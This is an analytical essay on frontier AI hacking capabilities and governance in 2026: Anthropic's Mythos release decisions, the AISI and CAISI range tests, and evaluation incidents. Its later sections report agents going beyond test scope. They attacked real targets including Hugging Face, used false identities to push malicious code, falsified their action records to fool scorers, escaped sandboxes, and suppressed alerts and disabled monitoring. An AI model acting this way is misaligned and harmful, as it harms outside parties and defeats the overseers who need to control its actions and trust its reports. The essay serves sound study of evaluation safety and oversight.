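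Anthropic put more weight on results from real software than on benchmarks. With little human guidance, Mythos Preview found zero-days in open- and closed-source programs, and in many cases built a working exploit. Anthropic wrote that some of the zero-days were in major operating systems and web browsers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* later gave the company's total as thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. In February, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500.

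The larger change is that Mythos Preview could often exploit the flaws it found, which Opus 4.6 could seldom do. Anthropic's researchers had counted that limitation as an advantage for defenders, and Mythos Preview weakens their argument. The model also fits OpenAI's description of a High model. OpenAI's Critical level would have been a closer call, partly because it allows no human intervention and Anthropic reported "minimal human steering".

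Outside partners also tested an early version of the model, which was the first to complete one of their private cyber ranges from start to finish. The ranges contained weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The model also completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security and no active defenders.

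The model failed two harder tests. It could not complete a range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit might have changed the outcome on the range.

These trials are only a partial check on Anthropic's own findings, because Anthropic chose the partners and summarised their results without saying who they were in that part of the card. But the UK's AI Security Institute reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete the institute's corporate range. The zero-days are harder for outsiders to assess. Maintainers can confirm each flaw, but publishing the details before a fix exists would help attackers, so until the fixes come out, outsiders largely have to trust Anthropic's total,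 which is in the thousands.

### The decision to withhold general release

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It attributed the decision largely to the model's hacking skills, which could speed up attacks if they were widely available.

The card's assessment under the scaling policy covered weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic could therefore conclude in that chapter that catastrophic risks "remain low" and still describe, in the chapter on hacking, a "step-change" that justified keeping the model off the market. A reader who looked only at the policy assessment would not have learned why Anthropic withheld the model.

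Anthropic called the defensive programme Project Glasswing. Its members were companies and open-source groups that maintain important software, and the terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored this use with probes and sorted requests into three categories.

| Category | Example | Glasswing partners | Plan for models on general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing computer worms | Monitor | Block |
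| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Monitor | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Detecting vulnerabilities | Monitor | No general block announced |

Anthropic did not block any category of request from its partners, because defenders also need to write exploits. Its main safeguard was choosing who could be a partner, with monitoring as a backup.

Choosing trustworthy users does little to limit what the model might do by itself. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and admitted that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first deployed them. It urged partners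 not to use even the final model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

### Judgement without a rule

Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model six weeks after its staff began using it, which is evidence that a developer can act on alarming results without a threshold. A threshold might have made this harder. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so could force it to adopt very burdensome safeguards or pause. Rules can also be read in different ways, as when OpenAI and the Midas Project argued over neighbouring columns of a table. Anthropic had no wording on hacking to defend, so it could simply call the model dangerous.

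The same freedom makes the decision easy to reverse. Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on general sale a month later, with no new safeguards, without breaking any rule on hacking in its scaling policy. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 that it was free to pause development even when the policy did not require it, which allowed caution but did not require it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the new policy ultimately depends on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

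A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also advertises the model, which makes its restraint harder to trust. Some readers had already dismissed the Opus 4.6 findings as advertising. Anthropic cited Mythos Preview's discoveries as evidence for regulation, and The Next Web described the company's support for regulation as "a positioning it has used before" to stand apart from competitors. The security practitioner Helton wrote in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that he could not tell whether Anthropic's access checks were meant to protect the public or to protect the company from liability for attacks that its models had accelerated.

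A commercial motive would not make the results false. Anthropic also published failures, such as those involving the industrial range and the sandbox, and embarrassing incidents from its own offices, which a company would be unlikely to include in an advertisement. The April decision looks sound on the evidence, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

The restricted release is a weak basis for predicting Anthropic's next decision. Anthropic justified version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by arguing that holding back alone can make the world less safe if competitors go ahead. The same reasoning could justify releasing a dangerous hacking model once another company sold a similar one. Anthropic could have amended a published threshold to allow such a release, but it would have had to do so openly and explain the change.

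### One model under two names

Anthropic had never planned to withhold such abilities permanently, and said in April that it would use what it learned from Mythos Preview to prepare later releases. In mid-2026 it released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is limited to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

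In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". Its scaling policy still had no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic was using "threshold" to describe a judgement it had made outside the policy.

According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, when Fable 5's cyber or biology safeguards flag a request, the system automatically sends it to an older Opus model. The user still gets an answer, but from a model with weaker hacking skills. OpenAI had used a similar method with GPT-5.3-Codex.

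The safeguards mainly inconvenience people with legitimate requests. Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards for hacking, biology and AI development together interrupted about 5% of his ordinary requests. If, hypothetically, one request in 1,000 were malicious and the safeguards stopped 50, including that one, the other 49 would be harmless. Mowshowitz found the interruptions annoying but accepted them. He thought the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was the older Opus 4.8 for every request, since Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5.

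After a suspension, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide at the start of July. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the company also gave more detail on how it decides whether to allow, monitor or block a request. At the same time, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how much a jailbreak unlocks. Such a scale matters more when the same model serves both the public and users with restricted access, because a jailbreak that switched off all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would give a member of the public something close to Mythos 5.

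Anthropic changed its restrictions again with the next two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as its strongest yet at hacking. It allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the model's safeguards otherwise blocked the same risky dual-use work as Fable 5's. Ordinary users therefore got a stronger model with a looser restriction. This is defensible if finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers, as Anthropic's researchers had argued in March. But they had based that argument on a model that was bad at exploitation, and it holds for Fable 5.1 only if the safeguards reliably stop users from using the model to exploit the flaws it finds.

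### From the model to the user

Capability thresholds classify models by what they can do. With Fable and Mythos, Anthropic accepted that the underlying model had the dangerous ability and based its restrictions on who was asking and what they asked for. A Glasswing partner and a student can send the same request to that model and get different answers. Version 2.2 had mentioned tiered access as something to consider, and by mid-2026 it had become Anthropic's main way of controlling the risk.

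Tiered access has a clear advantage over a single rule for everyone because defenders can use the model's abilities at once, and Anthropic can loosen or tighten one kind of request without withdrawing the whole model. A threshold depends mainly on measuring the model correctly, but tiered access also depends on Anthropic recognising dangerous requests, resisting jailbreaks and admitting the right people. Anthropic must also protect the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the company's filters.

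Admission may be the weakest of these. Helton compared Project Glasswing and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which reviews users who want to do offensive security work, to the identity checks that banks run on customers. He passed the review, which he called not "exactly robust", and could then get Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware. That is one person's experience with a weaker model than Mythos, and professionals sometimes write malicious code for authorised tests. Even so, a review that permits such work has to be much stricter than an ordinary account check.

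Published test scores also become harder to interpret. The hacking results for Mythos 5.1 show what a trusted partner can do with it, but what the public can do with Fable 5.1 depends on the safeguards too. Outsiders need results for both to judge the risk of a general release.

### The tiers in the compliance framework

Anthropic has capability tiers that cover hacking, but they are in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its scaling policy. It published the framework in December 2025 to meet the requirements of California's SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out a plan for complying with the law. Anthropic said the framework covers "cyber offense", weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for evaluating models against each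 risk.

The compliance framework also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the scaling policy. It covers large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. A major attack on hospitals or banks could reach those figures without destabilising global systems. This may explain why hacking stayed in the compliance framework after Anthropic removed it from the scaling policy, although the company has not given that as the reason.

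The split makes it harder to compare companies. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that every member had published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. From 24 February, that was true of Anthropic only if the compliance framework counts.

It is also unclear what role the tiers played in the Mythos Preview decision. Anthropic's announcement of the framework does not define them, and the cyber chapter of the system card does not assign the model to one. The chapter cites only the model's abilities as the reason for the restriction. If a tier had triggered it, the chapter would probably have mentioned that.

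Later versions of the scaling policy did not add a hacking threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed four serious risks that governments should address: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The scaling policy has thresholds related to all of these except cyberattacks, so Anthropic was asking governments to regulate a risk for which its own voluntary policy set no threshold. The following month, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made five changes, including a new definition of the automated research threshold, but still set no threshold for hacking.

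## Tests by the British and American AI institutes

A developer that tests its own model also chooses the outside testers and decides which results to publish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offer a partial check on this. Both are government bodies that publish hacking test results comparing models from several companies.

### Access without a veto

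AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In late 2024, when both were still called the AI Safety Institute, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Developers give the institutes more access than ordinary users get. AISI can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and CAISI has tested closed US models with similar safeguards off. The institutes' scores therefore measure what a model can do rather than what a member of the public could get it to do.

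AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". These collaborations don't let AISI demand access to a model or stop a release. In their reports on models such as Mythos Preview and Kimi K3, the institutes also don't judge whether a model has reached a company's capability threshold.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known hacking test is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has four linked sections, and the agent completes the attack by taking full control of the network. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

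In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. Later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from the two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI (2026) published the results of the joint test in July.

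| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models, as of July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare completion rates closely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The rise from three to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* recorded AISI's first published result for GPT-5.5 as two in ten, and the later figure of three changes little.

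AISI has better evidence that Mythos Preview improved. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The first version had failed it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was weak evidence of its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable. A developer that tests a model only once, before launch, could miss such an improvement.

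Mythos Preview was still improving on the range when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might get further. But the range has no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

A complete attack on the range is hard to match to a current threshold. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, which the range does not contain. The closest match is Google's old autonomy threshold, which covered fully automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google dropped that threshold seven months before Mythos Preview completed the range, and even it would have required the model to break into the network by itself.

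Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks in AISI's short hacking tests. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview in a later comparison, within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict its model. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% in that comparison and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

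### Measuring hacking ability in human time

AISI also uses its short tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a given chance of success. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then uses the model's results to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

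AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what it allows on its ranges. The cap lets AISI compare old and new models, but the results understate what the new ones can do. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

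These differences matter a great deal to a forecast. If the horizon is *H₀* today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H₀* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | Horizon after 1 year | Horizon after 2 years | Time until the horizon is 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | 39 months |
| 5.0 months | 84 minutes | 7.4 hours | 25 months |
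| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours | 23 months |
| 4.1 months | 122 minutes | 15.4 hours | 20 months |

AISI's revision of the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months would bring forward the date when models reach an eight-hour time horizon by well over a year. Even the difference between doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months leads to a twofold difference in time horizons after two years.

The rate in every row turned out to be too slow. AISI has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. By May 2026, less than eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, under the same token cap. Part of the jump comes from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest hacking models of its time. Six tasks are also a small sample, and people have been timed on few of them. AISI did not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off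 break from the trend or the start of a faster one, and its longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to settle the question.

Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for general software work. Lyptus Research tested hacking with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The exact rate is uncertain, but three sets of tasks point to a doubling time of about six months or less.

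OpenAI and Google do not state their cyber thresholds in hours of human work, so a time horizon does not show when a model will cross them. AISI also says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Time horizons are more useful for deciding how often to test. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer that tests every six months should expect the horizon to grow to about 2.4 times its length between tests.

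### The American comparisons

CAISI's published cyber evaluations of 2025 and 2026 mostly compare Chinese models with American ones. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading US models. It was only modestly better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had tested earlier.

In their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the institutes used ExploitBench as well as "The Last Ones". ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working exploit, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading US models did so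 on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

CAISI also rates models on a single scale of hacking ability. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. Kimi K3's rating is less certain than the others' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

How far open-weight models lag depends on the test. Kimi K3 averaged about as many steps on "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. That fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap looks larger on exploit development.

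The practical gap between Kimi K3 and the US models may be smaller for an attacker than either test suggests, because the institutes switched off the US models' safeguards, which the public cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks, and Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights.

### The July 2026 test incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI stopped the test within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

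AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

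By these numbers, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The 21% figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused.

The conditions of the test also contributed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

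It is less certain how clearly AISI had told the agents to stay inside the range. AISI acknowledged that it had not specifically told them to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI noted that the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. A human tester would infer from this that a stranger's software project was not a target.

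AISI could not say when the agent understood its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Its early findings were mixed. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

The incident exposed a weakness in how evaluators measure dangerous abilities. They remove a model's safeguards and give it realistic tools to find out the most it can do, but this also makes the test more dangerous. AISI admitted it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has since begun adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable.

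### Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI then built a safe test of this behaviour and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra received difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated everything that Astra's tools returned, so Astra could not reach a real system. OpenAI included the results in the model's system card in September 2026.

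Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods resembled those of Mythos 5 and included false identities. The instructions in these runs did not specify whether the internet was in scope. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

Clear instructions therefore cut the rate of attacks about thirtyfold, to 0.4%. At that rate, a laboratory that ran 1,000 such challenges would still expect about four attacks. In a subset of runs that AISI examined, Astra considered the scope of the task every time but often went beyond it. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

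Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified the environment as simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in a real one. AISI was still investigating this, and warned that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting.

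AISI reported on 28 September that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding rarely involves a nearly impossible hacking task with an open internet connection. AISI's result is more relevant to security testing, where those conditions occur.

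### Effects on releases and government positions

OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on its own tests and on work by the security company Irregular. It published AISI's finding about Astra's conduct but did not use it for the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* likewise attributes the conclusion to "our investigation". OpenAI's safeguards for Astra cover harmful actions that the model takes by itself, which is the danger AISI tested. But the reasons OpenAI gives for its stricter internal controls are the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability, not AISI's result.

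OpenAI had earlier weighed AISI's universal jailbreak of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and released that model anyway.

It is less clear whether AISI's tests influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. AISI tested the model before deployment but published its results after Anthropic had announced the restriction. It may have been one of the unnamed outside partners whose results Anthropic cited. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, after the July incident, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. Anthropic also said it would assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself. There is no documented change to a capability threshold as a result.

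Governments have used the results more directly, mainly to advise defenders. AISI tracks the pace of progress to help the British government prepare. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which turns such findings into advice for businesses and has published guidance on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the Kimi K3 test as evidence that American models were still ahead. The test also showed that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to release within days, could take over a small, weakly defended network without human help once given access to it.

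## The break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation

About two weeks before AISI's incident, OpenAI lost control of a much larger hacking test. In July 2026, AI agents taking the test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so safeguards that begin at release could not have prevented the harm.

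### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a given vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the research prototype, which was similar in scale. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these were impossible because the given vulnerability could not be exploited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these 198 tasks were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

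OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Those that joined were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. A few agents refused. The written reasoning of those that joined shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

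METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained that way. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

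Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to get the test answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR's explanation has better support, because its investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that many were already confident their tasks were impossible.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed five customer datasets. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. By then, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems.

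Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions with them, and it could remove non-public information from their report. Their review did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the evidence on that comes mainly from OpenAI.

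### What the framework required

Most cyber safeguards in the frameworks apply when a developer releases a model, as with Google's safety cases. OpenAI extends them to development only at its Critical threshold, where they apply "irrespective of deployment plans". Applying safeguards at release makes sense if the main danger is a criminal getting access to the model, but the research prototype harmed another company while it had no outside users.

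OpenAI's August post on the incident gives no rating for the prototype. It was High at most, because OpenAI later named Astra as the first model at the Critical level. The High level's security standard for the weights does not stop the model itself from attacking someone, so the relevant requirement was the disputed one about misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

It is debatable whether that requirement covered ExploitGym. Tens of thousands of agents is a large scale, but a test may not count as a deployment. In its first question to OpenAI, METR distinguished models that were "internally deployed" from those "used only for testing". OpenAI had also argued since February that the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

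OpenAI was therefore largely free to choose how to protect the test. Like AISI, it switched off the classifiers that block risky hacking requests. It also did not use the automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes down as it works. OpenAI already used these monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) paraphrases chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as saying that the monitors were not running on the prototype because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which states that the company had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training because it considered them the riskiest work.

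But before the attack began, OpenAI had evidence of what its agents could do. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were misusing an internal service. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
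| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, and closed the weaknesses it knew about |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents got out again by a new route |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face, told the company and disclosed the incident publicly |

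OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. The model was therefore underestimated partly because what some employees had already seen was not passed on.

### Testing a model before it has a rating

The incident exposed a circularity in capability thresholds. A model's rating determines its safeguards, but the developer has to test the model to rate it. The first serious hacking test therefore happens before anyone knows which safeguards the model needs. This test becomes more dangerous as models improve, and the developer also needs the result more.

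This problem doesn't force a developer to test without protection, because only some safeguards distort the result. A classifier that blocks exploit development would lower a capable model's score, but a stronger sandbox would not lower the score on the intended task. Neither would a monitor that only watches, unless it led someone to stop a legitimate run. OpenAI could have used both the sandbox and the monitor in July and still measured how well the models could hack.

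Other protections are harder to add. OpenAI later found that the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make the model's attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in this test. But different instructions might also change how well a model performs, so a developer would have to check that the score still reflected the model's full ability.

The July test also had measurement problems. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, agents falsified part of the record of their actions. The changes METR noticed were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. A developer still needs an accurate record to know what a model did and whether it solved a task honestly.

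Agents also achieved more together than they could alone. Some sacrificed their own tasks to run risky experiments for the group. METR thought even a long-running single agent of similar ability would probably have missed several of the group's milestones. A rating based on agents working separately could therefore understate what the same model can do when its agents cooperate.

One partial solution is to measure a model's tendency to attack in a simulation before running the live test. After the incident, OpenAI built such a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. As with AISI's simulated tests, a model might behave differently in a real environment.

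### The pauses and the new monitoring rules

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

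This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It is unclear how much the break-in contributed to the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it had another reason for caution because it determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. But the first restrictions came before that date, so they did not depend on a Critical rating.

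OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads.

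The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would have been fast enough in July, when agents spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems, if the monitors had detected the attack.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but not an independent test, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident. The monitors may also be vulnerable. According to Boone's (2026) account of California's complaint, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts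 and disable monitoring, and in November it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

The monitoring rule still depends on knowing roughly how capable a model is, but it applies well below Critical and before release. The strictest of OpenAI's new isolation rules go further. They cover Astra and all other work related to hacking, so they apply to a new model during a hacking test even if nobody has rated it. In August, OpenAI also promised to revise its framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together from training to deployment.

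### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It is asking the court to order OpenAI to change those practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each proven violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

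Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

The warnings in May and June support much of this claim. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents in the same test had taken over one of its internal services. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted a coordinated attack on another company. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. This finding would help the state if it can show that managers knew at the time. In OpenAI's favour, before it resumed testing, the company repaired the weaknesses it had found.

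OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

Other companies have had similar problems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes how a Meta model under development hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment. But if every major lab knew about the danger, it is easier to argue that OpenAI should have planned for it.

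### Containment or thresholds

Bonta blamed OpenAI's containment, saying that "OpenAI failed to keep them contained" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, likewise points to gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, thresholds had little to do with the break-in, because containment depended on how secure the sandbox was, whatever the model's rating.

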